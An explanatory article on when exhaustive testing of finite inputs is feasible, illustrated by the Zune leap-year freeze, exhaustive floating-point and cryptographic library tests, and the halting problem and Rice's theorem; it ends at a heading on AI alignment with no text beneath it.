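# Exhaustive testing of finite inputs in software and AI systems: when it is feasible and when it is required

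## Inputs, expected answers and what it means to test everything

An exhaustive test runs a system on every input it can receive and checks every answer. Most software accepts far too many inputs for this, so testers check a sample and hope that the system handles the rest correctly too. Some components, though, accept only a few thousand or a few million inputs, and a computer can test them all in seconds or hours. An exhaustive test of such a component can show that no input gives a wrong answer, which a sample cannot do. The subject belongs to software engineering, but it borders on theoretical computer science, which establishes limits on what anyone can decide about programs in general, and on the evaluation of AI systems. It also borders on ethics and law, because leaving out a check that takes almost no effort may be careless.

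### Programs as functions

A tester can treat a program as a function that takes an input and returns an output. The *input domain* is the set of all inputs the system can receive in the use being tested. *Input Space Partitioning*, a chapter of a testing textbook, defines the domain by the possible values of the input parameters, including global variables and the objects that hold the program's current state. State is whatever the system has stored from earlier that affects its answer now. For example, a door lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes. If the lock also shuts down after three wrong attempts, its response to the right code depends on a stored count of 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the domain has 40,000 combinations of code and count.

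Besides inputs, a test needs a way to determine whether each output is right. Testers call this the *oracle*, and it may be a written specification, a human judge or a second program. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), the international standard for general testing concepts, uses the term "back-to-back testing" for tests in which an alternative version of the system supplies the expected results.

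A *fault* is a mistake in the system, and a *failure* is a wrong result that the fault produces on some input. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes how a person's error produces a defect (another word for a fault), which may then produce a failure. Some faults cause a failure every time the code runs, others only in particular circumstances, and some never do. A fault can therefore remain in a product for years before anyone sees its effect.

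### The date routine that froze the Zune

On 31 December 2008 the 30-gigabyte model of the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, froze while starting up. The Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009) reported that an estimated one million players were affected. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that Microsoft blamed the way the player's clock driver handled the last day of a leap year and said the problem should resolve itself over the next 24 hours. According to the blog post *Leap year and the Zune* (2009), the driver apparently came from Freescale Semiconductor, which made the hardware it ran on. The post includes a version of the routine that anyone can run.

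The player stored the date as a count of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. To find the current year, the routine took away one year's worth of days at a time. In outline:

```
start with year = 1980
as long as days is more than 365:
    in a leap year:
        if days is more than 366:
            take 366 from days, go to the next year
    in any other year:
        take 365 from days, go to the next year
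```

For a date at the end of 2008, the loop runs 28 times, once for each year from 1980 to 2007, and subtracts a total of 10,227 days. Its next step depends on how many days remain.

| Date | Day count at start | Left over on reaching 2008 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2008 | 10,592 | 365 | The loop stops; the year is 2008 |
| 31 December 2008 | 10,593 | 366 | The loop never stops |
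| 1 January 2009 | 10,594 | 367 | One more turn leaves day 1 of 2009 |

When 366 days remain, the loop continues because 366 is more than 365. The year is a leap year, so the routine subtracts days only if more than 366 remain, and here it subtracts nothing. The year and the number of days remaining therefore never change, and the loop never ends. The player could start again only once its clock had moved on to the next day.

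The number of inputs a tester would have had to try depends on how the function will be used. ABC News printed the head of the original function, which takes the day count as an unsigned 32-bit number. Such a number has about 4.3 billion possible values, enough for more than eleven million years of dates, but a music player needs to handle only a small fraction of them. If the domain runs from the start of 1980 to the end of 2030, it has 51 years of 365 days plus 13 leap days, which makes 18,628 inputs.

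For each number from 1 to 18,628, the tester calls the routine, waits for at most one second, and compares the year and the day of the year with those from a calendar program known to be correct. The time limit is needed because a frozen routine never returns an answer. One second is generous, since a correct run needs at most 50 turns of the loop, and a player that took longer than a second to work out the year would be faulty anyway. The first failure comes at input 366, which is 31 December 1980. If the tester lets the test continue, they find 13 failures, one for each leap year, and wait about 13 seconds in total for them. The other 18,615 days together need fewer than half a million turns of the loop, which is very little work for a modern computer.

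An oracle may already have existed. A reader commenting on *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, relayed the finding that the same source file contained a second, almost identical routine without the fault. Another commenter, Michael Donnelly, remarked that a skilled developer feels uneasy about a tight loop like this one, but that not everyone feels uneasy enough to try it on all possible dates.

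### Four conditions

If a system f passes a test against an oracle g on every input in the domain D, the test has established that f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Because each input was checked individually, the tester does not have to infer from tested inputs how the system behaves on untested ones.

Passing every test shows that the system works only if four conditions hold. The list of inputs must be complete. The system must be *deterministic*, always giving the same output for the same input and state, and any state that affects the answer must be part of the input. The oracle must be right. The tested system and its environment must match those in use. The Zune routine shows how easily each condition can fail.

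A tester might build the list of dates by counting off days 1 to 365 for each year from 1980 to 2030. That makes 18,615 tests, or 99.93 percent of the domain, and the faulty routine passes them all because the 13 missing days are the only ones on which it freezes. This mistake is likely because the fault comes from assuming that a year has 365 days, and a tester who shares that assumption can leave out the inputs that would expose it.

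State is easier to overlook. Make's *Cause of ZUNE leapyear problem* explains that the player's software first read the clock towards the end of its start-up sequence. The list of inputs therefore has to include the stored day count as well as the press of the power button. If it included only the button press, one test would exhaust the input domain, and that test would have passed on 30 December 2008. A nondeterministic system can give different outputs from the same input and starting state, as language models often do. Even with the state listed, one run per input then records only one of several possible answers.

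An oracle can go wrong by checking too little. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Microsoft Issues Workaround For Zune Freeze* warned that the obvious repair, changing 366 to 365 in the inner comparison, replaces one bug with another. The loop then always stops, but on the last day of a leap year it subtracts 366 from 366 and reports day 0 of the following year. A tester who checked only for freezing would see 18,628 passes, 13 of them with the wrong date. An oracle can also contain mistakes. The otherwise careful Princeton post gives the day count for 31 December 2008 as 10,592, but by its own convention the count is 10,593. Anyone who copied that figure into a table of expected answers would have had a wrong entry for the day of the freeze. ISTQB notes that specifications and test scripts can have defects, just as code can, and that a system may meet every specified requirement and still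 not give its users what they need. An exhaustive test can have both problems because it can show only that the system agrees with the oracle.

An exhaustive test covers only the device and conditions it was run on. *The fix for the Zune leap year bug wait till midnight* (2008) reproduces answers in which Microsoft traced the bug to a part it used only in the 30-gigabyte model. Testing all 18,628 dates on a larger Zune would have found no failures, and that result would have been correct for the larger Zune. Physical surroundings matter too. ISTQB lists radiation and electromagnetic fields among the conditions that can cause failures without any programmer's error.

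### Large test suites, full coverage and proofs

People sometimes mistake other kinds of evidence for an exhaustive test, most commonly a large number of passed tests. A count of tests is of little use unless one also knows the size of the domain and which members are missing. A tester who tried the Zune routine on every day from 1 January 2005 to 30 December 2008 would get 1,460 consecutive passes, but the routine would freeze the player on 31 December.

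Full code coverage means that the tests have run every part of the code, by some definition of "part". Tests can achieve this without trying every input. In the Zune loop, day 732, which is 1 January 1982, is enough to run every statement. It sends the routine once through the leap-year subtraction and once through the ordinary one, and the answer is correct. A stricter rule, under which every yes-or-no decision must go both ways, would have forced the tester to include a day on which the routine fails. The same statement can give a right result on one input and a wrong one on another, so running it once checks it only for that input.

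A proof of correctness argues from the text of the program without running it, and ISTQB accordingly lists it beside testing as a separate form of quality control. *Leap year and the Zune* offers a corrected routine and a short proof that its loop must end. Each pass subtracts a full year from the day count, nothing inside the loop can prevent the subtraction, and the loop stops when the count reaches zero or less. This holds for every starting number, including dates long after 2030 that the exhaustive test does not cover. Proving that the resulting year is right takes a further argument. Reasoning from the text could also have caught the original fault. Pedro Vasconcelos, also commenting at Princeton CITP, pointed out that an automated analysis would have revealed a path through the loop on which none of its variables changes.

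Anyone who relies on a proof about source code must trust the compiler and the processor to carry out that code faithfully. An exhaustive test runs the finished product, including any errors the compiler introduced, and the tester doesn't need the source code. However, the result applies only to the inputs on the list, and a pass doesn't explain why the answers are right.

### "Exhaustive testing is impossible"

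Testers learn early on that "Exhaustive testing is impossible", the second of ISTQB's seven testing principles. In its syllabus, ISTQB states that "Testing everything is not feasible except in trivial cases" and advises testers to focus their effort using test techniques, priorities and risk assessment. ISO/IEC/IEEE define exhaustive testing as an approach that tries all combinations of input values and preconditions, where the preconditions include the required state of the system and its data. According to a note to the definition, this is infeasible in "nearly all non-trivial situations" because of the large number of possible tests.

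This advice is sound for whole products such as word processors and web browsers, which have more combinations of input and state than anyone could ever run. But both texts allow for an exception that the heading, the part people remember, leaves out.

The exception also applies to ISTQB's first principle, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and says that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none. This is too strong for a system that has passed on every input under the four conditions. The code may still contain a faulty line, but no input in the domain can make it produce a wrong result. Ahamed (2010) makes this exception in *Studying the Feasibility and Importance of Software Testing*, saying that testing cannot show the absence of flaws unless it is exhaustive.

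The standard calls exhaustive testing impossible because of the number of tests, so a "trivial" case must be one with few inputs. A case can be trivial in this sense even if the code is hard to get right or a failure would do great harm. The Zune's date routine was one such case, and its failure stopped about a million players.

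## When trying every input is affordable

A correct version of the Zune's date routine can process all 18,628 days in well under a second. Testing every input to another component might take an afternoon, or far longer than the age of the universe. A tester can usually work out roughly how long a full test will take before writing any test code.

### The cost of a full run

The time for an exhaustive test is

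T = N × t / p

where N is the number of inputs, t is the time for one test, including the check of the answer, and p is the number of processors sharing the work. No test needs the result of another, so the tester can give each processor its own stretch of the domain, and a thousand processors finish about a thousand times sooner than one. If the system stores state, t also includes the time to reset that state before each test.

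An input of b bits usually has 2^b possible values, and the bits of separate parameters add up. A function that takes two 8-bit numbers and one yes-or-no flag has 17 bits of input, or 131,072 possible inputs. Each additional bit doubles the time needed to test them all.

| Bits of input | Number of inputs | 320 tests a second | 1 million a second | 1 billion a second | 1 trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
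| 16 | 65,536 | 3.4 minutes | 0.07 seconds | under 0.001 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 27 | 134 million | 4.9 days | 2.2 minutes | 0.13 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 155 days | 1.2 hours | 4.3 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 54 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.8 million years | 571 years | 208 days | 5 hours |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.8 billion years | 585,000 years | 585 years | 214 days |
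| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^28 years | 10^25 years | 10^22 years | 10^19 years |

The slowest speed comes from a test of defence software described below. A billion tests a second is about the most a single core can do, and only on a very simple operation. A trillion a second takes a thousand such cores. At these speeds, one core can try every 46-bit input in a day, and a thousand cores can try every 56-bit input. Adding more processors soon stops helping, because going from 64 bits to 128 multiplies the work by 18 billion billion.

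### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra's remark that testing can never show the absence of bugs rests on a calculation of this kind. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university in Eindhoven with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which has 2^54 possible pairs of inputs. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and he estimated that testing every pair would take more than 10,000 years. (At 20 microseconds each, the total is about 11,400 years.) He concluded that exhaustive testing was out of the question even for a single component, and presented the remark as a corollary.

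A modern core can start about one multiplication per clock cycle, and it runs through a few billion cycles a second. If checking each answer is about as fast, a billion tests a second is a fair assumption, and the whole job takes about 208 days on one core or 5 hours on a thousand. The oracle, which supplies the expected answers, can't be the multiplier under test. One fast method is to hold the first number fixed and raise the second by one each time. The correct product then grows by the first number at every step, so a running total gives the expected answer each time. The tester has to trust the adder, but an adder is a simpler circuit than a multiplier.

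Anyone who can rent a thousand cores for an afternoon can now test every input to the multiplier that Dijkstra called untestable. His wider argument has held up better. He expected people's ambitions to grow along with their machines, and they did. Today's processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and a thousand fast cores would need 10^19 years to test all 2^128 pairs.

Dijkstra also gave a reason to care about single components. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With 1,000 components at 99.9 percent each, that probability is about 37 percent. Suppose 900 of them have few enough possible inputs to test them all, and all 900 pass or the programmer repairs those that don't. The probability that the whole program is correct then rises to about 90 percent, because only 100 components remain uncertain.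 Exhaustively testing components can therefore make a program much more likely to be correct, even when the program as a whole is far too large to test exhaustively.

### The price of checking the answers

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports test speeds from practical work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Ashmore's team built an automated test environment and used it on a control algorithm already in service, running 320 tests a second per core on ordinary hardware. He concluded that within 24 hours a 32-core machine could exhaustively test software that takes three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags.

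Those inputs total 27 bits, or 134,217,728 combinations. At 320 tests a second per core, 32 cores run 10,240 tests a second and finish in about 3 hours and 38 minutes. The estimate is conservative by a factor of more than six. The same machine could cover 29 bits in a full day.

The oracle took up almost all of the time in Ashmore's tests. It was a formal specification in the notation of the Vienna Development Method, which a tool executed to produce the expected answers. Each test took 3,125 microseconds, and the software under test accounted for about one of them, so making the software faster would have saved almost no time. An oracle that took 100 microseconds would cut the time for a 32-bit domain on the same 32 cores from nearly five days to under four hours.

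A tester can make the oracle faster by rewriting the specification as compiled code, though this can introduce mistakes. The tester can also check less. Ashmore suggests that when no oracle can capture all the requirements, tests can still check conditions that must hold before and after the software runs. These tests take less computation, but they show only that those conditions hold.

Ashmore also describes "partial exhaustive" testing. For example, a monitor may have to start a "make safe" action in certain dangerous conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, a tester can try them all, and the oracle is trivial because the right answer is always to act. At 320 tests a second, one core can run five million in a little over four hours. A pass shows that the monitor acts on every one of those inputs. It doesn't show how often the monitor acts needlessly, which Ashmore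 says a safety argument has to address separately. He wanted to use results like these as evidence that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

### Four billion floating-point numbers

The domain of this size that programmers use most often is the set of 32-bit floating-point numbers, or floats. Each float stores a sign, an exponent and a limited number of digits. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal, 2025) counts 4,278,190,080 finite numbers in the format. The other 16.8 million bit patterns represent plus and minus infinity and "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero.

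In *There's Only Four Billion Floats*, the programmer Bruce Dawson (2014) argued for trying every input. He had come across a blog post that promoted its rounding functions as fast and correct. Its `ceil` function, which should round a number up to the next whole number and leave whole numbers alone, gave wrong answers for many inputs, including 1. A programmer could easily make a mistake like this by dropping the fraction and adding one, which works for 1.5 and 2.3 but turns 1 into 2. Anyone who tests only numbers with fractions, because those are the ones that need rounding, will miss the error.

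At 50 million checks a second, one core can test such a simple function on every float in under a minute and a half. Slower tests can still finish in minutes. A note in the code of Oil Shell, a command-line program, links to Dawson's post and gives 12 minutes as the time for a single-threaded run over all floats.

Functions such as exponentials and logarithms need a better oracle, because the true value usually has endless digits and the computer must return one of a limited set of numbers. A result is *correctly rounded* if it is the number obtained by applying the chosen rounding rule to the exact value. This is hard to achieve when the exact value lies very close to a point where the rounded answer changes. Mikaitis and colleagues give the example of e^1.46875, which lies just above a number that can be represented in a format with eight binary digits. If a program adds up the standard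 series for the exponential as far as the eighth power and rounds toward zero, it gets the wrong answer, but adding one more term corrects it. Lefèvre and Muller had earlier found this input by exhaustive search. Once programmers know the hardest input, they know how precisely they have to calculate for all the others.

LLVM's *Exhaustive test for exp2f* checks a function that computes 2 to the power of a 32-bit float on every possible input. LLVM is a large open-source compiler project with its own mathematical library. The oracle is MPFR, a library that calculates to any chosen precision and rounds correctly. LLVM repeats the test in every rounding mode, such as to the nearest number or always downwards. The processor stores the mode as a setting, so it counts as state and multiplies the number of cases to test. With the four modes that the floating-point standard requires, 4.3 billion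 inputs become 17 billion cases. Testing in several modes can find errors. *RLIBM-ALL* (2021), which presents a library of correctly rounded functions, includes a comparison across five modes and reports that, for many functions, the widely used GNU and Intel libraries rounded some inputs incorrectly in at least one mode.

LLVM's test leaves a gap in its inputs. Comments in the file describe two ranges that together run from minus infinity to infinity, but the negative range starts at the hexadecimal pattern b0000000 instead of 80000000, where negative floats begin. The test therefore skips 805,306,368 patterns, which represent negative zero and negative numbers closer to zero than about −0.0000000005. It also skips the "not a number" patterns, so it covers about 81 percent of all patterns. The gap may be deliberate, because the exact result for such tiny inputs is so close to 1 that each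 rounding mode allows only one answer, apart from zero itself. The mathematical argument is good, but the test doesn't show that the code returns the right answers for these inputs.

An exhaustive test can also measure a function's largest error. Mikaitis and colleagues tested functions in the programming language Julia on every 16-bit and 32-bit float and on a selection of 64-bit floats. The largest errors they found in the 32-bit and 64-bit formats ranged from 0.49 to 2.4 times the gap between neighbouring numbers. The 32-bit figures are true maximums that a scientist can rely on when estimating the error of a longer calculation, but larger errors may exist among the untested 64-bit floats.

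Rust's *Float Parsing Tests* check the conversion of decimal text, such as "0.1", into a float. They also convert the text into an exact fraction and check that the float is the nearest available to it. According to a comment in Rust's code, the exhaustive version takes about an hour for 32-bit floats and is infeasible for anything larger. By default, Rust runs only the tests that take less than a few minutes, so someone has to start the longer ones explicitly.

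Despite its name, this test is exhaustive only over the numbers the parser can return. It writes every bit pattern out as text and has the parser read the text back. It does not cover every text the parser can receive, because there is no limit on how many digits a number can have. The hardest texts to parse are long ones whose values fall almost exactly halfway between two floats. Rust has other generators that produce texts with particular patterns, and it uses random inputs where it can't test every case.

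These functions all take a single number. Addition and raising x to the power y take two, and two 32-bit floats make 64 bits. A run that takes 86 seconds for one argument would take about 11,700 years for two, close to Dijkstra's estimate for his multiplier. Even at a billion tests a second, one core would need 585 years, so library developers have had to handle these functions another way. According to Mikaitis and colleagues, the CORE-MATH library provides correctly rounded 32-bit functions of one argument. For two arguments, it either returns a correctly rounded result or prints an error message if the input is a hard case that its developers didn't know about.

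### Making the domain smaller

Engineers can often design a component to have few enough inputs that testing them all is feasible, though each way of reducing the number adds an assumption.

Developers can restrict what the component accepts. The Zune's routine took a 32-bit day count. A 16-bit count would have reduced the domain to 65,536 values, enough to last until 2159, and a tester could have tried them all without guessing how long people would keep their players. This assumes that the rest of the system stays within the limit. If another part of the program calculates a count of 65,537 and truncates it to 16 bits, the routine receives a 1 and returns 1 January 1980, which is the correct date for the input it received but not for the original count.

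Sometimes inputs repeat a pattern, so testing one range can replace testing the others. The floats between 1 and 2 have the same digits as those between 2 and 4, with a different exponent. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) reports a test on every 32-bit float strictly between 1 and 2, combined with eight sizes of starting error, for a total of about 67 million cases. All the results were correctly rounded. Extending such a result to other floats requires assuming that the code behaves the same way in every range. It may not do so at the extremes, where results become too large or too small for the format. For square roots, the pattern repeats only in every second range, because doubling a number multiplies its root by about 1.41.

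Splitting a component often saves the most, because the tester then adds the sizes of the domains instead of multiplying them. Take Dijkstra's multiplier again, and write each 27-bit number as a high part of 13 bits and a low part of 14. The product becomes four small products, shifted and added:

(a₁·2^14 + a₀)(b₁·2^14 + b₀) = a₁b₁·2^28 + (a₁b₀ + a₀b₁)·2^14 + a₀b₀

If the designer builds the circuit this way, 604 million tests exhaust the four small multipliers. At a billion tests a second, that takes 0.6 seconds instead of 208 days. The additions need a separate test. A simple adder works column by column, as people do on paper, and each column has eight possible inputs because it receives two bits and a carry. The tester must then assume that the parts affect each other only through the connections in the design, and that those connections are wired correctly. Testing the parts separately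 can't reveal a wire that leads to the wrong column, so some tests of the whole circuit are still necessary. This is close to what Dijkstra recommended, since he thought the only hope lay in using the structure of a mechanism instead of treating it as a black box.

Using narrower numbers also makes exhaustive testing easier. A function of two 16-bit numbers has the same number of possible inputs as a function of one 32-bit number. bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has only 65,280 finite values. If the finished product uses the narrow format, the test covers the product itself, and the engineers only have to decide whether the format is precise enough.

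Testing a narrow version and shipping a wide one is riskier. Mikaitis and colleagues found seven Julia functions, including `log2` and `tanh`, that were correctly rounded on every 16-bit input but not on every 32-bit input. Going from wide to narrow isn't safe either. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) reports that GNU's and Intel's 32-bit functions gave some wrong results when reused for bfloat16. Even a correctly rounded wide result can become wrong if a program rounds it again. For example, 3.349 rounds to 3.35 at two decimals, which then rounds to 3.4 at one decimal, but rounding 3.349 directly to one decimal gives 3.3. *RLIBM-32* (2021) found this error in 32-bit results taken from CR-LIBM, a library that rounds correctly in 64 bits.

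### A signature library in miniature

The library libsecp256k1 creates and checks digital signatures for Bitcoin. It uses points on the curve y² = x³ + 7, whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a 256-bit prime, and a rule for adding two points to get a third. There are about 2^256 points, so testing the rule on every pair is impossible in practice, and cryptography therefore seems unsuited to exhaustive testing.

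In *Add exhaustive test for group functions on a low-order subgroup*, apoelstra (2015) noticed that the rule for adding points stays the same if the constant 7 in the curve's equation changes. With 4 instead, the curve contains a point P that produces only 199 distinct points when repeatedly added to itself. A test can add every pair of these points in 39,601 additions. Each sum is easy to check because adding i times P and j times P must give (i + j) times P, with i + j taken modulo 199.

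To check the method, apoelstra ran it on an old version of the addition function with a known fault. The test caught the fault when it subtracted 106P from P. The number 106 matters because it is a cube root of 1 modulo 199 (106³ = 1,191,016, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 199). On the real curve, a given point also has partners related to it in this way, but they are among about 2^256 candidates, so random tests would practically never hit one. The miniature has only 199 candidates, which makes such a pair easy to find.

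The method assumes that the code takes the same steps in the small group as in the large one, and the developers found several places where it didn't. The functions for signing and verifying didn't work with such small groups until apoelstra altered them, with what he called "a bit of surgery". The library also speeds up some calculations by splitting a large number into two parts. A reviewer asked how this could work in the small group when the constant it depended on belonged to the real curve. For small numbers the second part was always zero, so the tests had passed without using the shortcut. The developers then wrote an artificial splitting method for the small group. The tests now exercise the code that puts the parts back together, but they still don't cover the splitting code in the shipped library.

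The miniature also needs its own number code, which can have faults. *Exhaustive test improvements + exhaustive schnorrsig tests* (sipa, 2020) extended the method to another type of signature and corrected the way that code detected numbers that were too large. The tests have continued to spread through the library, and Bitcoin Core's *tests_exhaustive_impl.h* creates keys for an entire small group to test key exchange. The small groups have also shrunk. The default in *tests_exhaustive.c* (Poelstra, 2016) is a group of 13, because the full set of tests on the group of 199 would, in the developer's words, "take forever to run".

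Bounded-exhaustive tests of lists and trees try every structure up to a chosen size. They rely on a similar assumption that faults show up in small cases. For libsecp256k1, this assumption is reasonable for the rule for adding points but weak for the arithmetic underneath. The tests run the library's real arithmetic code, and the coordinates in the miniature are still full 256-bit numbers. But 13 points supply very few such numbers, so a mistake in carrying a digit that affects one multiplication in a billion would almost certainly go unnoticed.

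## Undecidable properties and what changes when the inputs are finite

Testing the Zune's date routine on all 18,628 days settles whether it is right. This is consistent with a well-known theorem that computer scientists often summarize by saying that no algorithm can work out what a program does. The theorem rules out a single method that works on every possible program, whereas the tester has to judge only one program and can stop any run that takes too long.

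### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles this only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input.

Suppose that someone had written such an algorithm, called `halts`. It takes the text of a program and an input, and it always returns a correct yes or no. Anyone could then write this program:

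```
contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program) returns yes:
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns yes and stops at once if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

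### Rice's theorem

The same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do, as Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. A *semantic property* concerns which outputs a program gives for which inputs, regardless of how its code is written. "Returns the right date for every day up to 2030" is a semantic property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not, and anyone can check it by counting. In its usual modern form, the theorem reads:

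> If at least one program has a semantic property and at least one program lacks it, then no algorithm can always determine correctly, from a program's text, whether the program has that property.

Formally, P is a set containing some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Such a function has no value for inputs on which its program never stops. Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs can output, but the idea is the same.

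The proof turns any checker for P into a solution to the halting problem. Take the property of returning the right date for all 18,628 days, and suppose that someone has a checker that can judge any date routine. Choose any program A and any input w, and write a new routine:

```
routine(days):
    run A on w and discard the result
    return the correct date for days
```

The routine returns the right date for every day if A stops on w, and freezes on every day if A never stops. A correct verdict on the routine would therefore also determine whether A stops on w. Since no algorithm can determine that for every A and w, the checker cannot exist. This holds whether the checker runs the routine, analyses its text or does both.

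The same argument works for another property if the last line is replaced with a program that has that property, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks it. If a program that never returns anything has the property, as with "never returns a wrong date", the last line should be a program that lacks it, and the two verdicts are swapped.

The property in this proof concerns only 18,628 inputs, so a finite list of inputs is not enough to avoid the theorem. Even a question about a single input can be undecidable. The encyclopedia article *Rice's theorem* gives the example "Does P terminate on 0?", where P is a program that takes a whole number.

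### One method for every program

Rice's theorem rules out only a general method, not an answer about a particular program. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For a single program and a single yes-or-no question, some algorithm always gives the right answer, because either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct. People may not know which, but they can use whatever proof or test suits that program to try to find out.

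This limit is easy to miss in short summaries. Sakharov writes in the online encyclopedia MathWorld that the theorem "basically states that only trivial properties of programs are algorithmically decidable." Without the word "semantic", this would mean that a program's number of lines is undecidable, though it is easy to check. A reader could also wrongly conclude that nobody can verify a particular program.

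William Howden proved a related result about testing in 1976. Testers would like a procedure that takes any program and produces a finite list of inputs that is *reliable*, meaning that a program that passes on the list is right on every input. Howden proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. A small example shows why:

```
watch(n):
    run A on w for n steps
    return 1 if A has stopped by then, otherwise 0
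```

Suppose the specification requires `watch` to return 0 for every whole number n. Each run ends, because it lasts only n steps. If a procedure could supply a reliable finite list for `watch`, a tester could run `watch` on every input in the list. A result of 1 would show that A stops on w. If every result were 0, `watch` would have to return 0 for every n, so A would never stop on w. The tester could therefore decide whether A stops on w in either case, which would solve the halting problem.

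A reliable list does exist for `watch`. If the program is right for every n, any list is reliable, and if it is wrong, any list that includes a failing number is reliable. Howden showed that there is no general way to find such a list. When the input domain is finite and the tester can write it out, no search is needed, because the full list of inputs is reliable by definition.

Testers can also rely on a finite list of inputs if they know enough about the program beforehand. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) considers a program and a correct version that both belong to a known finite set of candidates. Each incorrect candidate gives a wrong result on at least one input, so a finite number of inputs can expose them all. The paper also proves that the expected number of inputs needed is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. With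 a million candidates, that is about 20 if the logarithm is to base 2. If a tester knew that the Zune contained either the correct routine or the faulty one from the blog post, testing day 366 would show which. Testers seldom know this much, since programmers can make mistakes that nobody has listed.

Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* also starts from the point that the general problem is unsolvable, and it limits its method to control structures that a finite-state machine can model. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, like the door lock that counts wrong attempts. A tester still has to assume some limit on the number of states in the finished program. Without that assumption, the tester couldn't rule out a hidden counter that lets the program behave correctly throughout the test and fail one step later.

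### The argument from finite inputs

Exhaustive testing seems to escape these theorems by a simple argument:

1. The inputs are finitely many, and the tester can list them.
2. Each run ends within a known time.
3. The tester can judge each output.
4. Therefore, trying every input decides whether the system is right.

The conclusion follows from the premises, though each premise can be false. If they all hold, the test is sure to end, and the tester then has a complete table of what the system does. The tester can also use the table to check other properties, such as whether the system ever returns the same output twice.

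Testers cannot always list the members of a finite set of inputs. Suppose the specification covers only the day counts that the rest of the player's software ever sends to the date routine. This set is finite because each day count is a 32-bit number, but deciding whether the software ever sends the number 40,000 may require solving the halting problem for that software. Testers can avoid this difficulty by using a larger set that they can list, such as every 16-bit number, but they may then find and repair failures for day counts that the software never sends.

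The second premise matters most, and a program with only two inputs can violate it. A number is *perfect* if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Nobody has found an odd perfect number, and nobody has proved that there is none. Consider a program that should return whatever bit it receives:

```
copy(bit):
    start with n = 1
    as long as n is not perfect:
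        add 2 to n
    return bit
```

If an odd perfect number exists, `copy` returns the correct output for both of its inputs; otherwise it runs forever on both. A tester only has to try 0 and 1, but the test on 0 might run for a thousand years without showing which is the case. Proving in advance whether the test will finish would settle an open problem in number theory.

With a time limit, the tester can finish. If `copy` must return its bit within an hour, the test takes at most two hours. The program will almost certainly fail, and that result is useful to anyone who needs the bit. The limit changes the property being tested. "Returns the right bit within an hour" is not a semantic property, because two programs can give the same outputs for the same inputs while one takes a second and the other a century. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. The one-second limit in the Zune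 test had the same effect, which is why the same test procedure works on any date routine, including the one in the proof above.

If the tester already knows that every run ends, no limit is necessary, because waiting will always produce an answer. Knowing this does not help, however, if there are infinitely many inputs. The program `watch` stops on every input, yet the question whether it ever returns 1 is undecidable in general. Rice proved a broad version of this point. His theorem about sets of outputs still holds if one considers only programs that always finish, and even if one considers only the primitive recursive functions, a narrower class that programs can compute with loops whose number of turns is fixed before they start. The two conditions therefore have to hold together:

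| | Every run is sure to end | Some runs may never end |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many inputs, all listed | Decidable by running them all | Undecidable in general, even for one input |
| Infinitely many inputs | Undecidable in general, as with `watch` | Undecidable in general |

Adding a time limit moves a system from the right column to the left, and limiting the input size moves it from the bottom row to the top.

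The third premise, that the tester can judge each output, can fail when the outputs are programs. Suppose a tool offers ten menu options and writes a small program for each. Ten runs cover every input to the tool. But if the specification requires each program to eventually stop on every input, the tester has to solve the halting problem for those ten programs. Each may allow a special method, but the tester isn't guaranteed to find one. If the specification instead set a time limit and a finite list of inputs for the ten programs, the tester could check them mechanically by running each program on each listed input.

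### Finite memory

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M states. If the machine is deterministic and receives no input while it runs, each state determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever. A machine that has run for 2^M steps without stopping must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. Running the machine for 2^M steps is therefore enough, in principle, to decide whether it halts.

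On the frozen Zune, a monitor using this method would compare the year and the remaining days from one turn of the loop to the next. It would detect the endless loop after a single repeated turn, long before the one-second limit.

Other loops take far longer to repeat. If `copy` stores n as a 64-bit number and finds no perfect number, it goes through 2^63 odd numbers before it starts again at 1. At a billion numbers a second, that takes about 292 years, and the result would cover only odd numbers that fit in 64 bits. For a machine with one kilobyte of memory, 2^M is about 10^2466, and an ordinary laptop has millions of kilobytes. Finite memory therefore makes every question about a closed machine's behaviour decidable, but in most cases nobody could get the answer this way. A time limit based on the user's needs is much more practical than one based on the number of states.

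### Whether finiteness makes AI alignment decidable

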